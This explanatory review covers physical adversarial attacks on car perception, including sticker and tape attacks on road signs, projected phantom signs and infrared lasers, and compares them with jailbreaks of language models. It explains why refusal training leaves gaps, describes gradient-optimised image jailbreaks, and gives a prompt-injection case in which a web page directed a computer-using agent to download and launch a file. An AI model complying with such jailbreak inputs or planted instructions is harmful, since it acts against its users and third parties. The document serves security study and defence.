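# Physical attacks on vehicle perception, the safety engineering that answered them, and what carries over to jailbreak resistance in language models

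## How physical attacks and jailbreaks work

In a physical adversarial attack, an attacker changes the real scene, for example with a sticker on a road sign or a patch of projected light, so that a machine-learning system misreads it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to give a user help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Both work because a neural network that performs well on ordinary inputs can still fail badly on an input that someone has searched for. Vehicle engineers have long built safe machines out of parts that sometimes fail. Which of their defences have a working counterpart in language models depends on how each kind of attack works.

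### From camera image to brake pedal

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle sensing, divides the standard driving system into perception, planning and control. Perception starts with a camera image, stored as a grid of numbers. A neural network called an object detector turns the grid into a list of detections. Each detection has a box marking a region of the image, a label such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. The software drops any detection whose score is below a set threshold. Planning forecasts where other road users will go and picks a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each stage uses the previous stage's output as if it were correct, so if a stop sign is missing from the list of detections, the car doesn't brake for it.

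Some newer systems blur these stages. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, date the commercial shift to end-to-end driving to version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in 2024, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network running from camera to controls. "End-to-end" has since become a loose term. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that many systems called end-to-end still build maps and object lists internally, and some keep separate safety filters. These systems differ from older ones in that developers train the learned parts together to produce a good driving plan. The move to end-to-end systems makes only a limited difference to an attacker, because camera images still go into a neural network.

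### Why a small change can alter the output

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that they could make an image classifier give the wrong label by changing an image in a way that people could hardly see. They found the change by searching for whatever increased the network's error most. The same change fooled a second network trained on different data.

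Such inputs are called adversarial examples. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal definition. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$, an altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example if it lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and $f(x') \neq f(x)$, although a person would give both images the same label. A common measure of distance is the largest change to any pixel value.

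*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on a network. Suppose one unit of the network multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Shifting each value by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, raises the total by about 590 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so an attacker has to compute the pattern. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied this idea to a simple classifier of handwritten digits, its error rate rose to 99.9%,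 although people could still read the digits.

The arithmetic is correct, but it may not describe deep networks correctly. It assumes that the network behaves like a single weighted sum across a region containing both an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that it did not hold. The network was markedly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

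A more recent candidate is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and changing one disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this may be the main cause, though they acknowledge that the field has no consensus. Stevinson and colleagues built small networks in which they could control the overlap. The attacks that a standard search found closely matched those that theory predicted, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match, and random changes score about 0). They claim that superposition is enough to cause the weakness, but not that it is the only cause. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links superposition to the older idea that networks rely partly on patterns that predict the label well in clean images but do not survive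 small changes, and that training on adversarial examples makes networks drop these patterns.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

An attacker does not need to know the cause. It is enough to write down the goal as a quantity to minimise and let a computer search. For a digital image, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, write it like this:

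$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda\,\|\delta\|_p \;+\; J\big(f(x+\delta),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the change to it, and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants, such as "speed limit 45" for a picture of a stop sign. The loss $J$ measures how far the network's output is from that label, so a small loss means a successful attack. The term $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that size is weighted relative to the loss. The attacker searches for $\delta$ with the same method used to train neural networks, but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. The method repeatedly computes how the loss responds to each pixel and changes the pixels slightly to reduce the loss.

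A solution to this problem tends to fall apart on a real road. The car approaches, so the sign grows and its angle shifts. The light changes, the camera adds noise, and the printer gets the colours slightly wrong. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the disturbances into the problem itself, a method they named expectation over transformation. With the signs arranged so that lower is better, it reads:

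$$\min_{x'}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\,J\big(f(t(x')),\,y^*\big)\;+\;\lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\Big]$$

The altered image or surface pattern is $x'$. Each $t$ is one transformation it might undergo before reaching the network, with a particular distance, angle, brightness, amount of camera noise and colour error. $T$ is the full range of these transformations and their probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}$ is the average over it. The function $d$ measures how different the altered and original versions would look after the same transformation. In practice, the program draws a batch of random transformations at every step, averages the loss over the batch and adjusts the pattern to reduce that average. The result is a single fixed pattern that works across most viewing conditions.

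Athalye and colleagues used this method to 3D-print a turtle that a standard image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, and a turtle in two. The classifier labelled their modified baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. A wider range of transformations usually requires a larger change to the object, so a pattern that still works on a real road is generally visible to people.

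Eykholt and colleagues accepted visibility and made their pattern look like graffiti. Their version of the problem adds what a vandal with a printer would need:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda\,\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The mask $M_x$ is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, because an attacker can't alter the background. $\mathrm{NPS}$, the non-printability score, is zero when a printer can reproduce every colour in the pattern and rises as the colours move further outside the printer's range. Each $x_i$ is a picture of the sign from a collection $X^V$, and $T_i$ rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in that picture. The collection includes real photographs taken at different distances and angles, as well as artificially altered ones, because simulated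 transformations can miss physical effects.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

All these formulas assume that the attacker can compute $f$ and how it responds to each pixel. This is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the network's design and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and can at most observe the output for a given input. (Khan and colleagues also count a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the design but not the weights.) Production cars are normally black boxes, so attackers usually resort to a transfer attack. They compute the attack on a model they hold and then use it on the closed system, hoping that both fail in the same way. They often do. In the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the share of attacks that carried over from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal arrangements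 became more similar. An attacker can only guess how similar a public research model is to a carmaker's private one, and results on real cars have been much less consistent than results in the laboratory.

Attackers mostly try to make a detector do one of two things. A hiding attack makes it miss a real object. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Seeing isn't Believing* that this requires pushing either the detector's confidence that a bounding box contains an object or its probability for the right label below the threshold. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there.

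On a moving car, hiding a sign is harder than making a false one appear. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the camera could detect the sign, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. If a hiding pattern worked 90% of the time and the system took twenty independent looks, the sign would stay hidden in about 12% of approaches. Real looks are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but the chance of staying hidden should still fall as the number of looks rises.

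### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model starts with no tendency to refuse requests. In pre-training, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and it learns harmful material along with the rest. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the training that usually follows. Developers train the model on example answers written by people, and then on human judgements of which answers are better. Those judgements reward helpful and honest answers, as well as refusals when a request could lead to harm. The model therefore learns a tendency to refuse, but it still has the harmful knowledge from pre-training.

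Peláez-González and colleagues trace jailbreaks to three weaknesses in this arrangement. The aims of helping and of avoiding harm can conflict, and a model may help with a harmful request that looks like schoolwork. Safety training also covers far less than pre-training did, so it leaves out some subjects and styles of request. Even for those it covers, it may include too few examples for the model to keep refusing when someone rewords the request.

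People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, a term that the software developer Simon Willison introduced. Willison (2024) objected to the confusion, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his distinction. Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get past the model's safety training. Prompt injection targets an application built on a model, usually at the user's expense, and depends on the application joining trusted instructions and untrusted text into one input. Willison cites a 2024 example in which a web page told an AI agent operating someone's computer to download and launch a file, which the user had not requested.

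### The same search in both fields

People found most early jailbreaks by trying out different wordings. In 2023 Qi, Henderson and colleagues showed in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that the gradient-based search used in road-sign attacks also works on open language models that accept images as well as text. They adjusted an image's pixels to lower a loss, but the target was harmful text instead of a wrong label. One image found this way made a model comply with many harmful requests that it otherwise tended to refuse, including kinds not used in the search. The effect appeared in three models, and images computed on one had some effect on the others.

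Images made the search easier because a pixel value can be changed in small steps, with the loss showing which direction to move it, whereas a word can only be swapped for another word. When Qi and colleagues ran a comparable search over text, it took about twelve times as much computation. By their count, a small image that takes up 32 tokens of the model's input also has far more possible versions than 32 words from a vocabulary of ten thousand, around $10^{362507}$ compared with $10^{128}$.

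### The two attackers compared

The mathematics is shared, but the attackers' circumstances differ a good deal.

| | Attacker on a vehicle's perception | Jailbreaker of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Must put an object in the scene, or aim a light or signal from nearby | Can work remotely, through an ordinary account |
| Number of tries | Free rehearsal on a model the attacker holds; few tries on the real target, each needing a car to pass | Many cheap tries on the real target, until the provider steps in |
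| Limits on the input | Printable colours, the surface available, changing distance and light, the risk of someone noticing | Almost any text, and often images; it need not look innocent to a passer-by |
| Who is harmed | People in the car and others on the road | Mostly third parties; the user gets what he or she asked for |
| Agreed correct output | Usually yes | Often no |

The number of tries matters a great deal when testing a defence, because someone who can keep asking will find even a rare failure. The last row raises a different problem, which is how to decide what counts as a failure. A stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign, so anyone can check whether the detector found it. A language model's answers have no such fixed label. Peláez-González and colleagues note that people may prefer several answers equally, and that an answer can be helpful and harmful at once. A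 nurse and a poisoner might use the same words to ask about the lethal dose of a common drug. Researchers have to decide which answers were wrong to give before they can count successful jailbreaks, and two laboratories may well decide differently.

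## Stickers and tape on road signs, tested on production cars

Everyone agrees on the right reading of a road sign, but researchers have measured failure at very different points between the camera and the brakes. Most of the well-known success rates are for a neural network tested on photographs or video. In tests on production cars, success rates have been much lower for attacks that hide real signs, but the newest rates for attacks that make false signs appear are very high.

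### From stickers to tape

Eykholt and colleagues tested a sticker method they called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph from a set of fixed positions, and in 84.8% of sampled frames from a video shot while driving towards the sign. The driving test used a smartphone mounted on a car going at up to 20 mph and a network the team had trained on 17 kinds of sign, not a self-driving system. The team cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it. With looser, partly random crops, the rate averaged 70%.

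A car's detector, by contrast, has to find the sign first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that altered signs made by Eykholt's team did not fool two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Eykholt and most of the same team responded with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), which extends RP2 to detectors. In a laboratory video, a version of YOLO missed the altered stop signs in more than 85% of frames. One of the patterns, printed as a poster, also fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors.

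*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the computer security company McAfee, describes tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with cameras from the supplier Mobileye. The researchers designed stickers to fool their own classifier, and the stickers also made the Mobileye camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. They then removed stickers and found that a single two-inch strip of black electrical tape, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, was enough. Tesla's cruise control could take its target speed from the sign, so the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph and the driver had to brake.

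Over four days, McAfee ran 125 tests on the Model X with various arrangements of stickers and tape, according to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit*. The single strip made the camera misread the sign in 25 of 43 tries, or 58%. The cruise control set the wrong speed after every misreading, but the driver had to double-tap a lever to switch it on.

McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in autumn 2019. Both were interested, but neither announced a plan to fix the cars already on the road. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* reports that Tesla said it would not fix that generation of hardware. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera dealt with the problem, and a very limited test on a 2020 car supported this. In a statement to Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, Mobileye also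 said that the tape could fool a human driver too, that the camera was there to assist a driver and not to replace one, and that autonomous cars would check the camera against other sources such as crowd-sourced maps.

Mobileye had a point about the tape, because a longer middle bar does make a 3 look more like an 8. The alteration was closer to ordinary vandalism than to the optimised patterns in the research literature. Even so, a human driver would probably doubt an 85 mph limit on a 35 mph road. McAfee itself called the danger largely academic for the time being.

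### Thirty combinations on four cars

McAfee had tested one generation of one camera. Academic groups had tried only two of their sign attacks on commercial cars, each on a single model. Wang and colleagues investigated whether any of the published attacks worked on commercial cars in general.

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they call C1 to C4. By agreement with the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, which makes five pairings of a car with a kind of sign. They tried three hiding attacks against each pairing: the detector version of RP2, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, and FTE, which Jia and colleagues published in 2022. They computed each attack on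 two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, hoping it would transfer to the cars. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector and pairing.

None of the three attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. On the detectors used in the original papers, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates. The rebuilt version of Zhao's attack succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the original. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on production cars.

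The team ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They put the printed patterns on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign and drove each car past each one three times at 5 mph, the structure's speed limit. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would need it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign.

Every car displayed every unaltered sign. With the patterns on, 28 of the 30 combinations never hid the sign. The other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and Zhao's attack computed on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer attacks. The attacks also ranked differently than in those papers. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, but hid no signs,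 while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

With only three runs per combination, a single set of three failures is weak evidence, because an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. But 28 sets together are hard to attribute to chance. The team explain that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the light would have changed. They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands, including the brand they did not test, and assumes that all of a brand's models behave alike.

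### Why one glimpse can be enough

Part of the gap arises because the papers averaged over video frames, while the rooftop test averaged over whole approaches to a sign. Three of the four cars kept information from earlier frames. If they had not, the two averages would agree.

Wang and colleagues established this by parking the car, showing it a sign for one or three seconds, and removing the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there, and C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps an object for less than three seconds. These three cars kept the sign and its position until they had driven past it, however long that took. The team call this spatial memorization.

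They turned it into two formulas. Suppose a car can detect an unaltered sign from a distance $d$, drives at speed $v$, and must see the sign for a time $t$ before storing it. It covers a distance $vt$ in that time, so the approach consists of

$$m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

segments, each long enough for the car to detect the sign and remember it. Let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate in segment $j$. A hiding attack must succeed in all of them, so if the segments are independent of each other, the probabilities multiply:

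$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j$$

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, so its chance of success is

$$\mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\left(1-f_j\right)$$

Field measurements are usually coarser than this and give one success rate $f_i$ for each of $n$ distance bands. Each band then contains $m/n$ segments, so the formulas raise $f_i$ (for hiding) or $1-f_i$ (for appearing) to the power $m/n$.

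If an attack succeeds half the time in each of an approach's five segments, averaging over frames gives a 50% success rate, whether the attack hides a sign or makes one appear. The formulas give $0.5^5$, or 3.1%, for hiding a sign and $1-0.5^5$, or 96.9%, for making one appear.

Wang and colleagues then rescored the three hiding attacks with full access to the detector each attack targets. The last row averages the formula over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

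| Distance from the sign | RP2 | Zhao and colleagues | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| **Average over the bands** | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| **Whole approach, by the formula** | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

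The stretch of road where the attack works worst largely decides the result. FTE works well close to the sign, but by then the car has already driven through a stretch where it hardly works at all. The opposite is true of appearing attacks, which need to work only once. Zhao and colleagues designed a pattern within a pattern, the inner one for short range and the outer one for long range. When Wang and colleagues added this design to RP2's appearing attack, the average success rate over frames rose by 22 percentage points, but the estimate for the whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern was already almost certain to work once.

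### How much the memory explains

The formulas assume that segments are independent, but a pattern that fools a detector at 12 metres will probably fool it at 11. In the extreme case, all five segments in the example succeed or fail together, and both kinds of attack work 50% of the time. With some correlation, the success rate is between 3.1% and 50% for hiding attacks and between 50% and 96.9% for appearing attacks. Appearing attacks still succeed at least as often as hiding attacks, because they need to work in only one segment rather than all five, but the gap may be much smaller than the formulas predict.

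Attacks on C2's stop sign detection clearly did not succeed or fail independently from one segment of the approach to the next. At 5 mph, an approach of 50 metres takes about 22 seconds. If the car needs a second to store a sign, an attack that succeeded independently in 90% of one-second segments would hide the sign for the whole approach roughly one time in ten, and on three approaches in a row less than one time in a thousand. Two attacks hid the sign on all three of their approaches, so they must have exploited a weakness in C2's stop sign detector that persisted throughout the approach.

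The low overall rate in the rooftop test may understate the risk from hiding attacks, because the cars drove slowly and had many more chances to see each sign than they would have on an ordinary road. At 30 mph, a car would cover those 50 metres in less than four seconds, and by the same calculation the 90% attack would hide the sign in about two thirds of approaches.

C1 is a bigger problem for the explanation. It was the only car without the memory, yet it resisted all six combinations in all 18 runs, and both successful attacks were against a car that had the memory. If memory protected the cars, C1 should have been the easiest to fool. The scoring may account for some of this, since even without a memory, C1 could be scored as resisting an attack if the stop sign appeared on its display at any time before the car reached it. A simpler explanation is that most of the patterns did not transfer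 because they exploited weaknesses in public detectors that the carmakers' detectors do not share.

Wang and colleagues claim only that the memory may be a major factor. They cite a test on six public detectors, where the hiding attacks succeeded in 39.1% of frames on average. Applying the formula reduced this to 12.6% for a whole approach, not far from the 6.67% on real cars. But the real-car figure rests on two successes in 30, too few to distinguish it from 12.6%, and it would also be low if the attacks had failed to transfer. The team could rule out maps as the cause, because no map shows a temporary sign on the roof of a parking structure. Separating memory from transfer would require running the same detector with the memory switched on and off, which the makers' closed systems do not allow.

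So the memory makes a sign harder to hide, by an unknown amount, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient to stop these attacks. A car that stores every sign it glimpses will also store false ones, perhaps even one projected for only a moment. Attackers have an advantage when they can try many times and need to succeed only once, as a jailbreaker can by repeatedly rewording a request.

### False signs on production cars

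Ma, Wang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the rooftop study, tested that side of the prediction in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to search for a picture that a detector identifies as a sign even though it lacks the features people rely on, such as the word "STOP". One stop sign attack has a ghost painted where the word should be. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one.

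An attacker could get the same effect without machine learning by putting up a counterfeit sign. People are less likely to notice a disguised sign than a counterfeit one on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt. But the disguise is imperfect, as only 41% of those surveyed thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life.

Outdoors, with posters 60 centimetres across, detectors reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The rate was lowest for the stop sign at night, at 47.8%. Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars past the posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times in each arrangement, and cleared each car's memory of signs between runs. The cars' displays showed the false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning, in 97% of runs.

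This fits the appearing formula well, although an attack that succeeds in most frames hardly needs memory. The sample is also only two cars and two kinds of sign. Still, the contrast with the hiding tests is large, and it suggests that commercial systems are not robust in general. In those tests, they resisted a particular set of older patterns designed for hiding.

Software that filters out suspicious patches offered little protection. The most effective of three filters reduced DiffSign's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. The mildest filter barely affected genuine signs but let 83% of the attacks through.

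### From a misread sign to a wrong manoeuvre

In their tests on real cars, Ma and colleagues watched only the dashboard display, and a false sign there does not show that the car would brake in traffic. Researchers mostly use simulators to study the driving itself. *AD²* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of test by what they leave out. A model-level test checks one network's output against the right answer. An open-loop test runs the whole driving system on recorded data, so its decisions cannot change what the camera captures next. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, so a late or mistaken decision affects what happens next.

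In closed-loop simulation, DiffSign made the car stop for a false stop sign in all ten runs. Three older appearing attacks, including one by Zhao and colleagues, never did. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to range. In a separate outdoor check, the detector reported their poster from as far as 30 metres, but Zhao's only from about 15, which is too late to affect the car's decision. A single detection may be enough to display a sign on the dashboard, but it must come early to make the car stop. The appearing formula does not capture this because it treats all segments alike.

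A false detection may also have to persist before the car acts on it. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop sign pattern inside a picture of a red camellia and put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. With one pedestrian standing at the roadside, the driving system reported an average of 18 stop signs and fewer than four pedestrians per run. The attack worked when measured by the model's detections, but the car never stopped for it in ten runs. The car also never stopped when two pedestrians stood still, each wearing half of the picture. When the two walked alongside the car and so stayed in view, it stopped in five of ten runs.

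The same walking pair also stopped the car in three runs out of ten wearing the camellia with no hidden pattern, and in one run wearing plain shirts. Ten runs are too few to tell five successes from three, so the study is much stronger evidence that staying in view matters than that the computed pattern does. The researchers also tried 27 driving systems before settling on this one, the only one that reliably stopped for real stop signs.

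Other parts of a driving system can override a network that an attack has fooled. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, computed patches against three systems from a public driving competition, with full access to their networks. Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three. Patches meant to steer it off course all failed at first, even though they changed the path the network planned. Two of the systems have a rule that discards the network's planned direction when it strays too far from the GPS route, and a separate controller that turns the planned path into steering commands. With the rule switched off, one of these two cars left its lane, but the other still didn't, probably because of its controller. The GPS rule catches a wrong turn but not a needless stop, so a system's resistance to attack depends on what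 the attacker wants it to do.

Model-level success rates therefore do not measure the risk on the road, and they can overstate or understate it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system. RP2 had a model-level success rate of only 18.9%, but it hid a stop sign from a current production car in every run.

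Model-level rates remain common because they are quick to produce. A detector can process thousands of images overnight, while Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for three runs of each test. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports how often stickers along the edges of signs printed on A4 paper fool recognition models. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, report how far their patches lower the accuracy of three detectors. They used a driving simulator only to render views of trucks carrying the patches, which they then fed to a detector.

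## Projected images, lasers and flashing lights

A false sign needs to fool a car only once as the car approaches, so it can be very brief. An attacker can use a projector or a laser to put a pattern in front of the camera for a fraction of a second and leave nothing behind. Because these attacks compete with other light, most of them weaken or fail in strong sun.

### Phantom signs and pedestrians

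The simplest method is to project a picture of a sign. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi and colleagues tried this on the Mobileye 630 PRO, a windscreen camera that warns the driver but does not control the car. They fitted it to a Renault Captur and drove at about 25 km/h towards a white screen showing a projected speed limit sign. The camera could read a sign shown for only 100 milliseconds, and it read signs from 5 to 16 metres away, depending on their size.

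The team also altered the signs to find out which features mattered. The camera ignored speed limits on a star, a triangle and five other wrong shapes, but it accepted every wrong colour they tried. It read some non-existent limits as real ones, such as 88 as 80 and 190 as 110. In the final test, a drone projected a sign onto a building beside a city street with a 30 km/h limit, and the display in the passing car showed 90. Projection worked at all hours, but best in the evening and at night.

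Mobileye's executives told Ars Technica, for its article *Signs from above*, that this was not a vulnerability because the camera had read an image of a sign. As in its response to McAfee's tape, the company expected more highly automated cars to check the camera against other inputs, such as GPS.

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), some of the same researchers tested cars that control their own brakes. They call a projected or displayed object a phantom. A Tesla Model X with its cruise control set to 18 mph slowed to 14 mph for a pedestrian projected onto the road, even though the car also had radar, which cannot have detected a flat picture. In another test, the team hid a stop sign for half a second in an advertisement and played it on a television, which stood in for a digital billboard. Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The tests showed that these attacks can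 work but did not measure how often they succeed, and the cars' hardware is now several generations old.

### Checking whether a sign makes sense

A person would reject most phantoms because a speed limit doesn't belong on the wall of a house. The researchers tried to give the car a similar ability with GhostBusters, a detector that needs only the camera. Once the car's software has found a sign, four small neural networks each examine one property of it:

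- **Context:** this network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- **Surface:** this one receives the sign in full colour and looks for bricks or leaves showing through.
- **Light:** this one receives only brightness, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- **Depth:** this one receives the movement of each part of the picture between frames. As the car advances, a sign on a pole shifts against the background, while a projection moves with its wall.

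A fifth network combines the four results. The researchers split the task because a single network would mostly learn to rely on brightness, which would make it easier to fool.

They trained and tested the system on night drives, with phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. At a setting that gave no false alarms in the test, it caught 99.4% of phantoms, compared with 97.6% for a single network. It took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card. When they added it to seven public sign detectors, the average success rate of the attacks fell from about 90% to less than 1%.

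The main drawback of the check is the risk of ignoring a real stop sign. The test set held 5,108 images, including both real and projected signs. Even if every image had shown a different real sign and the check had raised no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 1,700, and a car in a city could pass 1,700 signs within days. An attacker might also exploit the check by shining a lamp on a real sign to make it look like a phantom.

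GhostBusters was fairly robust against attackers who knew how it worked. The combined system was more accurate than any one of its networks under eight kinds of computed attack, by over 50% on average. An attacker who projects an image controls its pixels but not the wall or the car's headlights, so fooling one network often makes another more likely to flag the image.

*bAdvertisement* (2022) used print instead of projection, specifically to get round defences designed for digital billboards. It hid a road sign in a printed advertisement of the kind carried on the side of a bus, and the Mobileye 630 PRO read it as a real sign. Ink on paper reflects light much as a real sign does, so checking brightness is little help and a defence must rely mostly on context and depth. Context also matters when there is no attacker. The paper shows a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and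 the moon for a yellow traffic light.

### Infrared light

Drivers can notice a phantom if they are looking, but they cannot see infrared light. Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond red. Most cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some carmakers leave the filter out so the camera works better at night. Infrared light then appears in the picture as a purple, magenta or orange patch.

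In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) made sign classifiers misread signs by aiming an infrared laser at the sign instead of the car, so the laser did not have to follow a moving target. A search program chose the size, position and power of the spot. With the camera standing still, a 26-milliwatt laser worked on a speed limit sign from up to 25 metres away. Beyond that, the beam spread too far and the attack always failed.

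In the driving tests, a car carrying a camera without a filter approached the sign from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 km/h. Classifiers trained on public data misread between 80% and 100% of the frames, by day and by night. But in the outdoor tests the laser was only 3 metres from the sign at night and 1.5 metres by day, and the daylight was weak, at 982 lux. The researchers expect strong sunshine to defeat the attack unless the laser's power exceeds 500 milliwatts, a level they considered too dangerous to test.

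They also built software that detects attacks by looking for speckle in suspiciously coloured areas of an image. Speckle is the grainy pattern that laser light makes when it bounces off a rough surface, because its waves are in step and interfere with each other. The software caught 96% of attacked images by day, with false alarms on 2.7% of clean ones. At night it caught 92%, with false alarms on 6.7%, a rate that would make a car hard to use.

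A detector that relies on laser speckle should miss light from an ordinary lamp, which produces none. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, shone an infrared torch through a transparent film printed with a pattern, using equipment that cost less than $50. They could choose which wrong sign the classifier would report, and their tests included a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. They had to build a different detector for this attack.

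Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, used a spinning fan fitted with infrared LEDs. When the camera's exposure is long enough to cover a full turn, the moving lights merge into a bright disc over the sign. The condition is

$$t_{\mathrm{exp}} \geq \frac{1}{f_{\mathrm{rot}}}$$

where $t_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the exposure time and $f_{\mathrm{rot}}$ is the number of turns per second. In bright daylight, a camera may need an exposure of only a thousandth of a second, and the fan would have to turn at least 1,000 times a second to keep up. The attack therefore suits dusk and night. In an indoor car park, with a car approaching from 30 metres away at up to 10 km/h, seven classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of the frames, depending on the classifier and the run.

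Adding an infrared filter to the same type of sensor stopped this attack completely. Two classifiers that had misread every image then read every one correctly. The filter should also work against the laser and the torch, since all three attacks depend on the light it removes. But it costs money and makes the camera worse in low light, and Zimmer and colleagues add that it can make lane markings harder to detect. Refitting cars already on the road may be impractical.

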